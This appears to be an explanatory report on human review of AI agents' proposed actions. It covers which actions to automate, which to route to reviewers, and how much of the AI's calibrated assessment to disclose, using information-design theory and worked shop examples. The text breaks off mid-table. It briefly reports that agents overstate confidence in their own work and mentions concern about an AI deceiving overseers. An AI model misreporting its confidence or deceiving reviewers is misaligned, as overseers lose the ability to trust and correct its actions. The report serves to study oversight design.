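# Choosing which AI actions humans review and how much of the AI's assessment they see

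## The three choices: automate, send to review, disclose

In human review of AI actions, a person checks some of an AI system's proposed actions before they take effect. For example, an online shop might run its customer service with an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks in many steps and can operate other software. The agent proposes refunds, emails to customers and changes to the shop's files. With each proposal it gives an AI assessment, which is its estimate of the probability that the action is acceptable. Acceptable means roughly that a competent employee with all the facts would approve the action.

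If employees had to check every proposal, the shop would save little by using the agent. So someone has to write a rule, and whoever writes it is the designer. The designer chooses which actions the software handles alone, which ones go to a reviewer (the human overseer who checks actions), and how much of the AI assessment the reviewer sees. One possible rule treats four proposals like this:

| Proposed action | AI assessment | What happens | What the reviewer sees |
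|---|---|---|---|
| Refund for a parcel that the courier lost | 0.97 | The software runs it | Nothing |
| Email offering a discount to an angry customer | 0.70 | A reviewer decides | 0.70 |
| Refund three weeks after the return deadline | 0.40 | A reviewer decides | 0.40 |
| Deletion of a folder of old invoices | 0.04 | The software blocks it | Nothing |

Automating a case means running or blocking the action based on the AI assessment alone. For example, the software runs the refund for the lost parcel and blocks the deletion of the invoices. If the assessments are accurate, running an action rated 0.97 is right 97 per cent of the time, and blocking one rated 0.04 is right 96 per cent of the time. In general, automating a case with assessment θ gives the correct decision with probability max(θ, 1 − θ), which is lowest, at 0.5, when θ is 0.5. This treats all mistakes as equally bad, so a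 shop that considers a lost folder worse than a wrong refund would have to weight its mistakes.

Delegation means sending the case to a reviewer, who makes the decision. Her advantage is private information, meaning anything she knows or finds out about the case apart from the AI's message. For example, she may remember that the customer who asked for a late refund had called before the deadline.

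When a case is delegated to a reviewer, the designer must also decide how much of the AI's assessment to show her. The table shows full disclosure, where the reviewer sees the exact assessment. The designer could instead use pooling, where several different assessments share one message, such as the label "uncertain" for everything between 0.3 and 0.75. Or the designer could show her nothing. A policy specifies, for each possible assessment, whether the software or a reviewer decides and what the reviewer learns.

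Under such a policy, the reviewer does not choose which cases reach her. She must decide every delegated case, and the designer controls only what she knows when she decides. Many deployed agents instead ask for approval repeatedly, and the reviewer chooses which requests to read and which to approve without reading. There the number also affects whether she opens the case, so a model of that situation has to start from her limited attention.

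### Calibrated assessments

The theory requires the AI's assessments to be calibrated, meaning that each score matches how often actions with that score are acceptable. Of all the actions rated 0.8, for example, 80 per cent should be acceptable. Suppose the agent rates ten refunds at 0.8. If it is calibrated, we expect eight of them to be acceptable, but ten cases are too few for a test, because a calibrated agent would still produce six or fewer acceptable refunds about one time in eight. Chance matters much less over a thousand refunds. If the shop's records show that only 600 of those were acceptable, the score is too high, and the designer can correct it without changing the AI by having the software replace 0.8 with 0.6. Replacing every raw score with the observed share of acceptable actions gives a recalibrated assessment.

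In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, which applies information economics to AI-assisted decisions, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) call calibration a fairly weak requirement for this reason. The designer needs past cases with both the raw score and the correct answer, and has to recalibrate as the mix of cases changes. Getting the correct answers is probably the hard part. The shop won't learn whether a blocked refund would have been fine unless someone checks, so it would have to review a sample of the cases it automates.

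AI agents' raw confidence scores have needed a lot of correction. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 programming tasks, then asked each model for the probability that the finished code solved the problem. GPT-5.2-Codex gave an average of 73 per cent, but only 35 per cent of its solutions worked. The figures were 77 and 22 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro, and 61 and 27 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5. The paper describes using such estimates to accept highly rated code automatically and send the rest to human reviewers, but warns that poor calibration makes this dangerous. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) similarly concludes that agents' stated confidence is useful for ranking cases but needs recalibrating before it can be used as a probability.

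Kaddour and colleagues recalibrated GPT-5.2-Codex's scores with Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve from raw scores to observed outcomes. The average gap between stated and actual success fell from 0.42 to 0.01. But because the curve always rises, recalibration didn't change the order of the scores, and a working solution scored higher than a failed one only 58 per cent of the time. Most solutions would now score near 0.35, the overall success rate, so the recalibrated scores would be of very little use to a designer deciding which cases to automate.

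The reliability of an agent's confidence score also depends on when the agent gives it. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked agents doing long web-research tasks for their confidence at every step. At the end of a task, the agents' confidence ranked a success above a failure about 85 per cent of the time. Halfway through, no signal the researchers tried did better than 60 per cent. The agents kept changing their line of search, so an early score often referred to one they later abandoned. Both studies measured success on whole tasks, and it may well be easier to judge whether a single refund is acceptable. Still, a designer should be wary of a score that an agent gives to one action in the middle of a long task, even after recalibration.

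### Information design

Once the designer has a calibrated assessment, they have to choose how to pass it on. Economists study such problems as information design. A sender commits in advance to a rule for which message to send in which circumstances. A receiver who knows the rule gets the message, updates her beliefs and acts. The sender cannot pay her or change her options, and influences her only through what she knows.

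*Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design* (Kamenica, 2019) uses school grades to explain the field. A school adopts a public grading policy, and employers read the grades. A school that gives only coarse grades may get its students better jobs than one that reports ability exactly, even though employers understand how the grades are assigned.

The modern literature grew out of *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) and its example of a prosecutor who wants a judge to convict as many defendants as possible. Of every 100 defendants, 30 are guilty, and the judge convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. An investigation that always uncovers the truth brings 30 convictions. The prosecutor gets 60 with an investigation that flags all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones, because a flagged defendant is then guilty with probability one half and the judge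 convicts. The judge knows exactly how the investigation works and cannot make better decisions given its results. Her beliefs also average to the true rate of guilt, since 0.5 for 60 defendants and 0 for the other 40 gives 0.3 overall.

The result depends on Kamenica and Gentzkow's assumption that the prosecutor is committed to reporting whatever the investigation finds. This assumption is reasonable in the shop because the designer writes the message rule into software, which applies it to every refund. Unlike the prosecutor and the judge, the designer and the reviewer normally both want correct decisions. AI safety researchers worry most about a different situation, in which the AI itself is the sender and may be trying to deceive. *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists information design as a priority, but mostly for that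 situation. In the review problem, the AI supplies a number and the designer decides what to do with it.

### Merging assessments without changing their average

Suppose the AI rates half of the shop's delegated cases 0.2 and the other half 0.8. Among 100 cases, the 50 rated 0.2 include 10 acceptable actions and the 50 rated 0.8 include 40. Under full disclosure, the reviewer can tell the two groups apart. If the designer pools them, the reviewer sees the same message for all 100 cases. Fifty of the 100 actions are acceptable, so the disclosed probability, which is the probability that an action is acceptable given the message, is 0.5, and the screen could show that number as the message.

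The designer could also choose a policy in between, attaching the same message to all the cases rated 0.8 and to ten randomly chosen cases rated 0.2. Of the 60 cases with that message, 42 have acceptable actions, so the disclosed probability is 0.7. For the other 40 cases, it remains 0.2.

Across the 100 cases the disclosed probability averages 0.5 every time:

- full disclosure: 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.5
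- complete pooling: 1 × 0.5 = 0.5
- partial pooling: 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.5

No rule for messages can change this average, because messages don't change how many of the actions are acceptable. A rule can keep the AI's assessments as spread out as they are or merge them, but it can't spread them further. Sending 0 for half the cases and 1 for the other half would also average 0.5, but to do so truthfully the designer would have to know which actions are acceptable, and the designer can't tell that from the AI's assessments.

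Mathematicians call the outcome of such merging a mean-preserving contraction. Let F(s) be the share of cases with an AI assessment of s or less, and G(s) the share with a disclosed probability of s or less. Then G is a mean-preserving contraction of F if

∫₀ᵗ G(s) ds ≤ ∫₀ᵗ F(s) ds for every t between 0 and 1, with equality at t = 1.

The equality keeps the average fixed and the inequality rules out extra spread. Agarwal and colleagues, drawing on earlier work in information design, explain that a designer can produce the disclosed probabilities G by some rule for messages exactly when G is a mean-preserving contraction of F. This simplifies the design problem, because any choice of labels, colours and scales on a reviewer's screen affects the disclosed probability only through how it merges the assessments.

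### Algorithmic triage

Computer scientists had already worked on the routing part of the problem, which they called algorithmic triage. In *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019) studied photographs of the back of the eye, which doctors check for damage from diabetes. Doctors made errors on about 5.5 per cent of the images. Using an algorithm for every image lowered the error rate to about 4 per cent, but giving some images to the algorithm and the rest to doctors lowered it further, to roughly 3.5 per cent. This division helped partly because the algorithm's mistakes were concentrated, with none on some 40 per cent of the images, and partly because automation freed doctors' time, so that more of them could look at each remaining image.

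In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) trained two functions together: a classifier that predicts the answer and a "rejector" that decides whether to hand the case to a human expert. When all errors are equally bad, the ideal rule is to hand over a case if the expert is at least as likely to be right as the classifier's best guess. Training them together lets a classifier of limited capacity focus on cases where the expert is weak.

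Both approaches leave out how seeing the AI's assessment could change a human's accuracy on a case. Raghu and colleagues let accuracy improve with the effort that doctors spend, but their main model ignores how knowing the algorithm's prediction might affect the doctors, which they say would be hard to model in advance. Mozannar and Sontag take the expert's recorded decisions as given.

Routing changes what a reviewer should believe about the cases she receives, even if she never sees an assessment. Suppose the shop's agent makes 1,000 proposals, 600 rated 0.95 and 400 rated 0.5, so that 77 per cent are acceptable overall. If the designer automates the 600, only half of the proposals that still reach the reviewer are acceptable, and if she understands the policy, she will be more suspicious of each one than before. Her accuracy on those 400 cases may change even though the cases are the same.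 Agarwal and colleagues include this response in their framework by making accuracy a function of the disclosed probability. This report calls that function the reviewer accuracy function, V(x).

### Whether more information is always better

It seems obvious that a reviewer should see the AI's exact assessment, because the extra information cannot make her best available decision worse. If she sees 0.2 or 0.8, she can always act as if she had seen 0.5.

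But the argument is about the best decision she could make, which may not be the one she does make. She may trust the 0.8 too little or too much. She may also check the case less carefully after seeing it, and so bring less private information to the decision. The argument also assumes that she shares the designer's goals and has time to take in the number.

*Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making* (Guo and Spiess, 2026) constructs a case in which more information does harm even though the goals are shared. Guo and Spiess used data on about 1,500 homes around Minneapolis and simulated a reader who doesn't consider why the algorithm picked the facts it shows her. The simulated reader did better with ten well-chosen features of each home than with all 43. Because this reader is a statistical model and the features are facts about houses, the result does not carry over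 directly to an employee who sees a score of 0.8 next to a refund. The designer needs to know how often that employee decides correctly at each score she might see.

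## How reviewer accuracy determines the best policy

The reviewer accuracy function V(x) supplies that information. It is the share of cases that reviewers decide correctly, by running an acceptable action or blocking an unacceptable one, when the disclosed probability is x. Suppose the shop's screen shows 0.7 next to 500 refunds, and a later audit finds that reviewers decided 350 of them correctly. Then V(0.7) is about 0.70. This is disappointing because about 350 of those refunds are acceptable, so the reviewers would have done as well by approving all 500.

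A reviewer may have useful private information, distrust the AI, or check less carefully when the AI's number looks reassuring. V records only the net effect of all this on her accuracy. Agarwal and colleagues show that V is all the designer needs to know about reviewers to find the best policy, which is why they call it a sufficient statistic. For example, reviewers might do badly on actions rated 0.9 because they trust the AI too little or themselves too much. If both explanations produce the same V, they lead to the same policy. The argument assumes that messages affect accuracy only through the disclosed probability, which won't be exactly true in practice.

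This saves the designer many experiments, because there are infinitely many ways to merge assessments into messages and nobody could test them all on real reviewers. The designer can show exact assessments for a while, record how accurate reviewers are at each one, and calculate how well they would do under any other policy. The calculation needs only V and the distribution of the AI assessments, F. With enough data, the designer could also estimate V separately for refunds and file deletions, or for new and experienced reviewers, and give each group its own policy.

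### If reviewers decide every case

Suppose first that the shop doesn't allow automation, so the designer chooses only the messages. Any rule for messages produces some distribution G of disclosed probabilities, and G has to be a mean-preserving contraction of F. The designer's problem is therefore to

maximise ∫₀¹ V(x) dG(x) over all mean-preserving contractions G of F.

The integral is average accuracy, with the accuracy at each disclosed probability weighted by the share of cases that get that probability. Under full disclosure, G equals F. If the designer discloses nothing, every case has the same disclosed probability φ, the overall share of acceptable actions, so accuracy is V(φ).

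Here is an invented example. The AI rates 30 of 100 actions at 0.2, 40 at 0.5 and 30 at 0.8. Reviewers who see these scores decide correctly 75, 62 and 78 per cent of the time, so V(0.2) = 0.75, V(0.5) = 0.62 and V(0.8) = 0.78. Under full disclosure they get

30 × 0.75 + 40 × 0.62 + 30 × 0.78 = 70.7

of the 100 actions right on average. If they see no assessments, the disclosed probability is 0.5 for every action, and they get 62.0 right.

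Two actions, one rated 0.2 and the other 0.8, illustrate where the difference comes from. If the reviewer sees both scores, her average accuracy is (0.75 + 0.78)/2 = 0.765. If the designer pools them, both have a disclosed probability of 0.5 and her accuracy is only 0.62. On a graph of V, the straight line between the points at 0.2 and 0.8 passes well above the curve at 0.5.

A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its curve never falls below the curve. When V is convex, pooling any two assessments never raises accuracy. More complicated message rules only merge more assessments, in different proportions, so they can't beat full disclosure either. This follows from Jensen's inequality, by which the average of V over the separate assessments is at least as high as V at their average.

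*Optimal information disclosure* (Kolotilin, 2018) gives the general theorem. Its main example is again a school that chooses a grading policy, but here the employer also interviews the student, which gives the employer private information like a reviewer's. When the sender's payoff depends only on the average that the receiver infers from the message, full disclosure is best if and only if that payoff is a convex function of the average. Kolotilin also shows that the designer can check whether full disclosure is best by comparing assessments two at a time. If revealing every pair is at least as good as pooling it, in whatever proportions, then no message rule does better than full disclosure.

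If V is a straight line, the choice of messages makes no difference. Disclosing nothing is best if the tangent to V at φ lies on or above V everywhere.

### If V is not convex

Reviewers could also be more accurate when they know less about the AI's assessment. In a second invented example, the AI rates 20 actions at 0.1, 30 at 0.4, 30 at 0.6 and 20 at 0.9. Reviewers do well on clear cases, with V(0.1) = V(0.9) = 0.88. When they see 0.5, they check thoroughly and reach 0.70, but when they see 0.4 or 0.6, they rely on the AI's rating and reach only 0.66. V is linear between these points.

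Full disclosure gets 40 × 0.88 + 60 × 0.66 = 74.8 of the 100 actions right. If the designer pools the cases at 0.4 with those at 0.6 and still shows the others exactly, all 60 middling cases are shown as 0.5, and the total rises to 40 × 0.88 + 60 × 0.70 = 77.2.

But how does the designer know that some cleverer rule wouldn't do better still? Dworczak and Martini (2019), in *The Simple Economics of Optimal Persuasion*, developed a way to check. The designer looks for a convex function p(x) that is never below V(x). For any feasible distribution G,

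average of V over G ≤ average of p over G ≤ average of p over F.

The first inequality holds because p is never below V. The second holds because p is convex, so merging assessments can't raise its average. No message rule can therefore be more accurate than the average of p over the AI's original assessments, so a policy that reaches that average is optimal.

In the example, let p fall linearly from 0.88 at x = 0.1 to 0.70 at x = 0.4, stay at 0.70 until x = 0.6, and rise linearly to 0.88 at x = 0.9. This function is convex and never below V. Its average over the AI's assessments gives 40 × 0.88 + 60 × 0.70 = 77.2 correct decisions per 100 actions. Pooling the middle achieves the same number, so no other rule for messages can do better.

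Dworczak and Martini interpret p(x) as a price and the designer as a consumer who uses the original distribution of assessments to buy disclosed probabilities. An optimal policy has a matching price function as long as V meets some regularity conditions (Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues, 2023, *Optimal persuasion via bi-pooling*), so the check is available in most cases a designer would care about.

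Where to pool depends on where V fails to be convex. Agarwal and colleagues describe two shapes:

- **A hump in the middle.** The designer should pool moderate assessments and disclose extreme ones, as in the example just given. This can happen when information from the AI strongly crowds out the reviewer's own effort.
- **A downward bend near each end.** The designer should disclose moderate assessments, pool the low ones into one message and pool the high ones into another. This can happen when reviewers under-respond more to extreme assessments than to moderate ones.

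As an example of the second shape, suppose the AI rates half of a group of actions 0.85 and half 0.99. Reviewers are right 82 per cent of the time when they see 0.85 and 83 per cent when they see 0.99, because they hardly react to the extra confidence. Showing the exact scores therefore gives an average accuracy of 82.5 per cent. Pooling the actions and showing the average score of 0.92 for all of them raises accuracy to 84 per cent.

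Kolotilin works out how far such pooling should extend. At the upper end, the designer chooses a cutoff and gives every assessment above it the same message, so the disclosed probability is the average of those assessments. The tangent to V at that average must lie on or above V throughout the pooled range and meet V at the cutoff, where the designer is indifferent between revealing an assessment and pooling it. The same condition applies at the lower end, and V must be convex between the two cutoffs.

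Even if V has several humps and bends, the best policy has a fairly simple form. Arieli and colleagues prove that, when assessments vary continuously, some optimal policy divides the scale into intervals and, within each one, either shows the exact assessment or uses at most two messages. In one of their examples, the sender uses two messages for assessments between 0.1 and 0.6, with average assessments of 0.2 and 0.4, and one message for assessments above 0.8, with an average of 0.9. The sender shows the exact assessment everywhere else.

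Two messages are enough because an interval with a third can be adjusted without reducing accuracy. Suppose an interval has messages with averages of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. The designer could move a few cases from the middle message to the outer two, or from the outer two to the middle, while keeping the overall average fixed. These changes have exactly opposite effects on accuracy, so at least one doesn't reduce it. The designer can keep going in that direction until the interval can't be adjusted further. It then has at most two messages or has split into simpler pieces.

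I expect few designers to need such elaborate rules. To use them, a designer has to estimate V precisely enough to show that a hump is real, and reviewers have to understand what each message means.

### Adding automation

Now suppose the designer may also automate. A reviewer is right with probability V(x), while running the action is right with probability x and blocking it with probability 1 − x. The designer takes whichever is best, so the accuracy they can reach at x is

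W(x) = max{V(x), x, 1 − x}.

The designer then solves the same problem as before with W in place of V, maximising ∫₀¹ W(x) dG(x) over all mean-preserving contractions G of F. After finding the best G, the designer sends a case to a reviewer if V(x) is at least as large as both x and 1 − x, and automates it otherwise.

In the first example, automation is right 80 per cent of the time on the actions rated 0.2, because the software blocks them, and 80 per cent of the time on those rated 0.8, because the software runs them. Reviewers manage only 75 and 78 per cent on these actions. On the actions rated 0.5, automation is no better than a coin toss, and reviewers are right 62 per cent of the time. The four policies compare as follows:

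| Policy | Correct decisions on the 30 rated 0.2 | On the 40 rated 0.5 | On the 30 rated 0.8 | Total out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review everything, disclose nothing | – | – | – | 62.0 |
| Automate everything | 24.0 | 20.0 | 24.0 | 68.0 |
| Review everything, full disclosure | 22.5 | 24.8 | 23.4 | 70.7 |
| Automate 0.2 and 0.8, review 0.5 | 24.0 | 24.8 | 24.0 | 72.8 |

The first row has only a total because V gives the reviewers' accuracy over the whole pool and not within each group.

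Under the last policy, showing the AI's assessment to a reviewer who understands the policy gives her no new information, because every action she receives has a score of 0.5. The assessment still raises accuracy, but only by determining which actions she reviews.

Disclosure can help again when the delegated cases differ. Suppose the AI had rated 20 of the 40 middling actions at 0.4 and the other 20 at 0.6, with V(0.4) = 0.64 and V(0.6) = 0.65. Reviewers who see these scores get 12.8 + 13.0 = 25.8 of the 40 right, compared with 24.8 if they know only that the average is 0.5, a gain of one correct decision per 100 actions. The gain is small because automation has already removed the cases with the most informative scores, and V doesn't curve much over the remaining range.

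A designer who hides the assessments has to account for how routing changes reviewers' beliefs. Suppose the designer automates only the 30 actions rated 0.2 from the original 100 and sends the other 70 to reviewers without their scores. Of these 70, 44 are acceptable, so the disclosed probability is about 0.63. The AI never gives that score in this example, but the designer needs to know V(0.63) to predict how well the policy will do. If V(0.63) is 0.66, reviewers get 46.2 of the 70 right, and the total is 70.2 correct decisions out of 100. With full disclosure of the same 70 cases, the total would be 72.2.

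If V is convex, then so is W, because x and 1 − x are straight lines and the maximum of convex functions is convex. Fully disclosing the AI's assessment in delegated cases therefore remains optimal when the designer adds automation. Agarwal and colleagues recommend this policy for their fact-checking task, where V was approximately convex but below the accuracy of automation for confident assessments.

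Automation can also make a non-convex V harmless, because a downward bend in V matters only where reviewers are more accurate than automation. In the example with scores of 0.85 and 0.99, pooling raised reviewers' accuracy from 82.5 to 84 per cent, but running all of these actions automatically would be right 92 per cent of the time. Pooling extreme assessments because reviewers under-respond to them may therefore be useful mainly where a person has to make every decision.

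A hump in the middle is different, because automation is least accurate there. In the second invented example, the designer should automate the actions rated 0.1 and 0.9, where automation is right 90 per cent of the time and reviewers 88 per cent, but should still pool those rated 0.4 and 0.6. This policy gives 40 × 0.90 + 60 × 0.70 = 78.0 correct decisions.

### Why a perfect reasoner never does worse than the AI

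In the examples so far, reviewers sometimes do worse than they would by following the AI. A correctly informed Bayesian reviewer never would. Such a reviewer knows what the AI's message means and how reliable her own checks are, combines the two by Bayes' rule, and tries to make as many correct decisions as possible. Bayes' rule gives

odds after her check = x/(1 − x) × (probability of her finding if the action is acceptable)/(probability of her finding if it is not).

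Suppose the reviewer's check gives either a good or a bad result, and is right 70 per cent of the time whether or not the action is acceptable. If the AI assigns a probability of 0.6 that the action is acceptable, the odds are 1.5. A bad result multiplies these odds by 0.3/0.7, which lowers the probability to about 0.39, so she blocks the action. If the AI assigns 0.8, the odds start at 4 and a bad result lowers the probability only to about 0.63, so she runs the action despite the result.

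So she goes by her own check when the AI assessment is between 0.3 and 0.7, and follows the AI outside that range. Her accuracy is

V(x) = max{1 − x, 0.7, x}.

This is never below max{x, 1 − x}, because she can always ignore her own findings and do what the AI assessment suggests, which is right with that probability. She departs from it only when her findings make another decision more likely to be correct.

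Her V is also convex. Consider any fixed rule for turning findings into decisions, such as "run the action if the check gives a good result". Let a be the share of acceptable actions that the rule runs, and b the share of unacceptable actions that it blocks. At a disclosed probability of x, the rule is right with probability

x × a + (1 − x) × b,

which is a straight line in x. The reviewer uses whichever rule is best at each x, so her accuracy follows the highest of these lines, and the highest of several straight lines is always convex. The argument needs a and b to stay the same as x changes. They do if she puts the same effort into every check and her findings are independent of the AI assessment once we know whether the action is acceptable.

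For such a reviewer, full disclosure without automation gives the highest possible accuracy. Agarwal and colleagues also note the converse, that any convex V that never falls below max{x, 1 − x} could belong to a Bayesian reviewer with some source of independent information.

If accuracy is all that matters, automation can therefore help only when reviewers use their information incorrectly. Reviewers' time also costs money, which is a second reason to automate. When the AI assessment is above 0.7 or below 0.3, the Bayesian reviewer's check never changes the decision, so paying for it is a waste. If a review costs 5 per cent as much as a wrong decision, it is worthwhile only when it raises accuracy by more than 0.05, which happens when the assessment is between 0.35 and 0.65.

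Another reviewer makes the same checks as the Bayesian but ignores the AI, so his accuracy is 0.7 whatever the screen shows. If he decides every case, he is less accurate than she is, because he trusts his own check even on actions the AI rates 0.05 or 0.95. Once the designer automates everything below 0.3 and above 0.7, the two are equally accurate, because the software follows the AI in exactly the cases where he should have. The match is exact only because their checks have two possible results. If a check could also produce stronger or weaker evidence, the Bayesian would also gain some accuracy in the middle range by weighing that evidence against the AI's score.

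### When some mistakes cost more than others

So far all mistakes have counted equally, even though the shop would rather make a customer wait for a refund than lose a folder of records.

The framework can handle this, because V doesn't have to measure accuracy. Agarwal and colleagues allow any objective whose expected value depends only on the disclosed probability, and the choice of objective can change which policy is best. With their experimental data, full disclosure is still best if the designer wants reviewers' probability estimates to be as close as possible to the truth. If the designer wants reviewers to follow the AI as often as possible, the best policy uses only two messages.

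The following calculation with unequal costs is an illustration and not one of their results. Suppose running a harmful action costs 9 and blocking a good one costs 1. For an action with AI assessment θ, the expected cost of running it automatically is 9(1 − θ), and the expected cost of blocking it is θ. Running is cheaper only if

9(1 − θ) < θ, which means θ > 0.9.

Without reviewers, then, the software should block an action even if it has an 85 per cent chance of being fine.

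Now add reviewers. Each review costs 0.1 in time. Reviewers miss 20 per cent of harmful actions and block 10 per cent of good ones, whatever the AI assessment. The expected cost of a review is

0.1 + 9 × 0.2 × (1 − θ) + 1 × 0.1 × θ = 1.9 − 1.7θ.

The costs at several assessments are:

| AI assessment | Block automatically | Run automatically | Review | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 7.20 | 1.56 | Block |
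| 0.50 | 0.50 | 4.50 | 1.05 | Block |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.80 | 0.54 | Review |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.37 | Review |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.29 | Review |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.09 | 0.22 | Run |

Review has a lower expected loss than blocking when 1.9 − 1.7θ < θ, which means θ is above about 0.70. It has a lower expected loss than running the action when 1.9 − 1.7θ < 9(1 − θ), which means θ is below about 0.97. So the designer should block actions with θ below 0.70, run those with θ above 0.97 and send the rest to reviewers.

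Reviewing an action rated 0.5 is a bad idea here, even though that rating is the most uncertain. Half of such actions are harmful, and reviewers let a fifth of those through at a cost of 9 each. These misses alone cost an average of 0.9 per action reviewed, while blocking the action without review costs 0.5. A reviewer who saw the score might become stricter, but even if she blocked every such action, the total would be 0.6 because the shop would still pay for her time.

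Review reduces expected loss the most for actions rated 0.9, where running and blocking have the same expected loss. If running a harmful action is L times as bad as blocking a good one, this point is at L/(L + 1), which is 0.5 when L is 1 and 0.99 when L is 99. With the same reviewers, reviewing an action rated 0.99 when L is 99 has an expected loss of about 0.40, including their time and mistakes, compared with 0.99 for running or blocking it automatically. But the range of ratings where review is the best option narrows to between about 0.96 and 0.997.

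A shop that sends every action rated between 0.4 and 0.6 to reviewers because the AI is unsure about them could therefore be paying for reviews that increase its losses. With the costs in this example, its reviewers should check actions that the AI rates as probably fine.

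## Do reviewers respond only to the disclosed probability?

A designer who uses V to predict the results of a new policy relies on measurements made under an old one. In the previous section, pooling the actions rated 0.4 with those rated 0.6 raised predicted accuracy on them from 66 to 70 per cent. The 70 per cent came from reviewers judging actions the AI had rated exactly 0.5. The prediction is correct only if reviewers do equally well on a mixture of actions rated 0.4 and 0.6.

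Agarwal and colleagues assume that the message affects reviewers' accuracy only through the disclosed probability x. This implies that wording doesn't matter. If 70 per cent of the actions with an amber badge are acceptable, reviewers must be as accurate when they see the badge as when they see "0.7". It also implies that when one message covers actions with different AI assessments, only the average assessment matters. Reviewers must then be as accurate on an even mixture of actions rated 0.5 and 0.9 as on actions all rated 0.7.

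The designer can mostly avoid the wording problem by always showing the disclosed probability as a number, as Agarwal and colleagues did in their experiment. But no display can guarantee that only the average matters, because that depends on what reviewers know about the cases.

### When the assumption holds

As in the previous section, a reviewer's accuracy depends on the share of acceptable actions she runs, the share of unacceptable actions she blocks, and x. If the message affects those two shares only through x, then it also affects her accuracy only through x. Agarwal and colleagues describe several kinds of reviewer for whom this is true.

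One reviewer who responds only to the disclosed probability is the Bayesian reviewer from the previous section, as long as her private information is conditionally independent of the AI assessment. That is, once we know whether an action is acceptable, knowing the AI's score doesn't help us predict what her check will find. Suppose her check gives a good result for 70 per cent of acceptable refunds and 30 per cent of unacceptable ones. Conditional independence requires both rates to be the same whether the AI rated the refunds 0.2 or 0.8.

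Her results will still tend to agree with the AI's ratings. She gets a good result for 62 per cent of all refunds rated 0.8 and 38 per cent of those rated 0.2, because more of the refunds rated 0.8 are acceptable. Conditional independence rules out any agreement beyond this. That assumption would fail if a forged delivery note fooled both her and the AI.

The assumption can also hold if a reviewer decides how carefully to check after she sees the message. Suppose she weighs the risk of a mistake against her time, and what she learns from a given amount of effort depends on the message only through x. Then she puts in the same effort for any two messages with the same x.

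Even biased reviewers can satisfy it. In a model that the economist David Grether proposed in 1980, people give each piece of evidence too much or too little weight:

odds after her check = (x/(1 − x))^α × (probability of her finding if the action is acceptable/probability of her finding if it is not)^β.

A Bayesian has α = β = 1. Suppose a reviewer has β = 1 but α = 0.5, so she under-responds to the AI. If the disclosed probability is 0.8, her odds start at 2 instead of 4. A bad result from a check that is right 70 per cent of the time lowers them to about 0.86, a probability of 0.46, so she blocks an action that the Bayesian would run. But she makes this mistake for every message with an x of 0.8, so V still predicts her accuracy.

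### A reviewer who knows what the AI knows

The assumption is less likely to hold when the reviewer and the AI draw on the same information. Agarwal and colleagues discuss the extreme case, in which the reviewer's information is perfectly correlated with the AI's, so she already knows anything she could learn from its assessment.

Suppose the screen shows 0.5 for every refund in two groups. In the first group, the AI rates every refund 0.5 and the reviewer is just as unsure, so she decides correctly half the time. In the second, the AI rates half the refunds 0 and the other half 1, and the designer has pooled them. The reviewer knows which are which, so she decides every case correctly. Her accuracy differs between the groups even though the disclosed probability is the same, so no single number can serve as V(0.5).

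Hiding the scores in the second group would not change this reviewer's accuracy, but a designer who measured V under full disclosure would find V(0.5) = 0.5 and predict a fall from 100 to 50 per cent. The designer would therefore greatly overestimate the benefit of full disclosure, although it is still as good as any other policy for this reviewer.

In practice, the overlap is usually partial. Refunds that are easy for the AI may also be easy for people, for instance when the courier's record settles the matter. Reviewers would then do better on a mix of refunds rated 0.1 and 0.9 than on refunds rated 0.5, even if the screen showed 0.5 for all of them. In Agarwal and colleagues' fact-checking experiment, the correlation between people's unaided assessments and the AI's was 0.20 among false statements and 0.13 among true ones. Conditional independence therefore did not hold exactly, but the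 experiment was very far from the extreme case. The next section covers how well V predicted accuracy in that experiment.

### A weaker assumption

Agarwal and colleagues also consider a weaker assumption, under which reviewers' accuracy may depend on the whole mix of AI assessments behind a message, but still not on its wording. Accuracy may then differ between a 0.5 that stands for a mixture of 0s and 1s and a 0.5 that stands for uncertainty. This makes the general design problem much harder, because the designer would need to know reviewers' accuracy for every possible mix of scores, and there are far too many mixes to test.

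Full disclosure can still be the best policy, though. Let Ṽ(μ) be the accuracy when a message covers the mix of scores μ, and suppose Ṽ is convex, which here means that merging two groups of cases under one message never raises their average accuracy. Then splitting each message in any policy into the separate scores it covers never lowers accuracy, so the best policy is full disclosure in every delegated case, as it is when V is convex.

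The reviewer who knows everything the AI knows passes this test, since she gets every 0 and every 1 right whether or not the designer merges them. Any Bayesian reviewer also passes if her effort is fixed and she understands how her information relates to the AI's, because she can ignore any extra detail. This holds however much her information overlaps with the AI's.

But the designer can't confirm that Ṽ is convex by looking at V, because V contains no data on mixtures. In the earlier example, reviewers who saw the scores averaged 76.5 per cent accuracy on equal numbers of actions rated 0.2 and 0.8, and V predicted 62 per cent if the designer pooled the two groups by hiding the scores. If clear cases are also easier for people, the true pooled figure might be 68 per cent. Hiding the scores would then reduce accuracy by less than predicted, but it would improve accuracy only if the pooled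 figure exceeded 76.5 per cent. The designer can measure pooled accuracy by hiding the scores on a sample of cases.

A recommendation to pool is less secure because the predicted gain from pooling 0.4 and 0.6 depended entirely on reviewers' accuracy for actions rated exactly 0.5. These may differ in kind from actions rated 0.4 or 0.6. I would want to see a trial of the pooled message before a shop adopted it.

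### Calibrated scores that mislead

If reviewers misunderstand how the AI's score relates to their own impression, Ṽ may not be convex, and showing the score can make them less accurate. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, show that perfect calibration doesn't prevent this misunderstanding. Here is an invented example with 200 refunds:

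| AI assessment | Reviewer's first impression | Refunds | Acceptable refunds |
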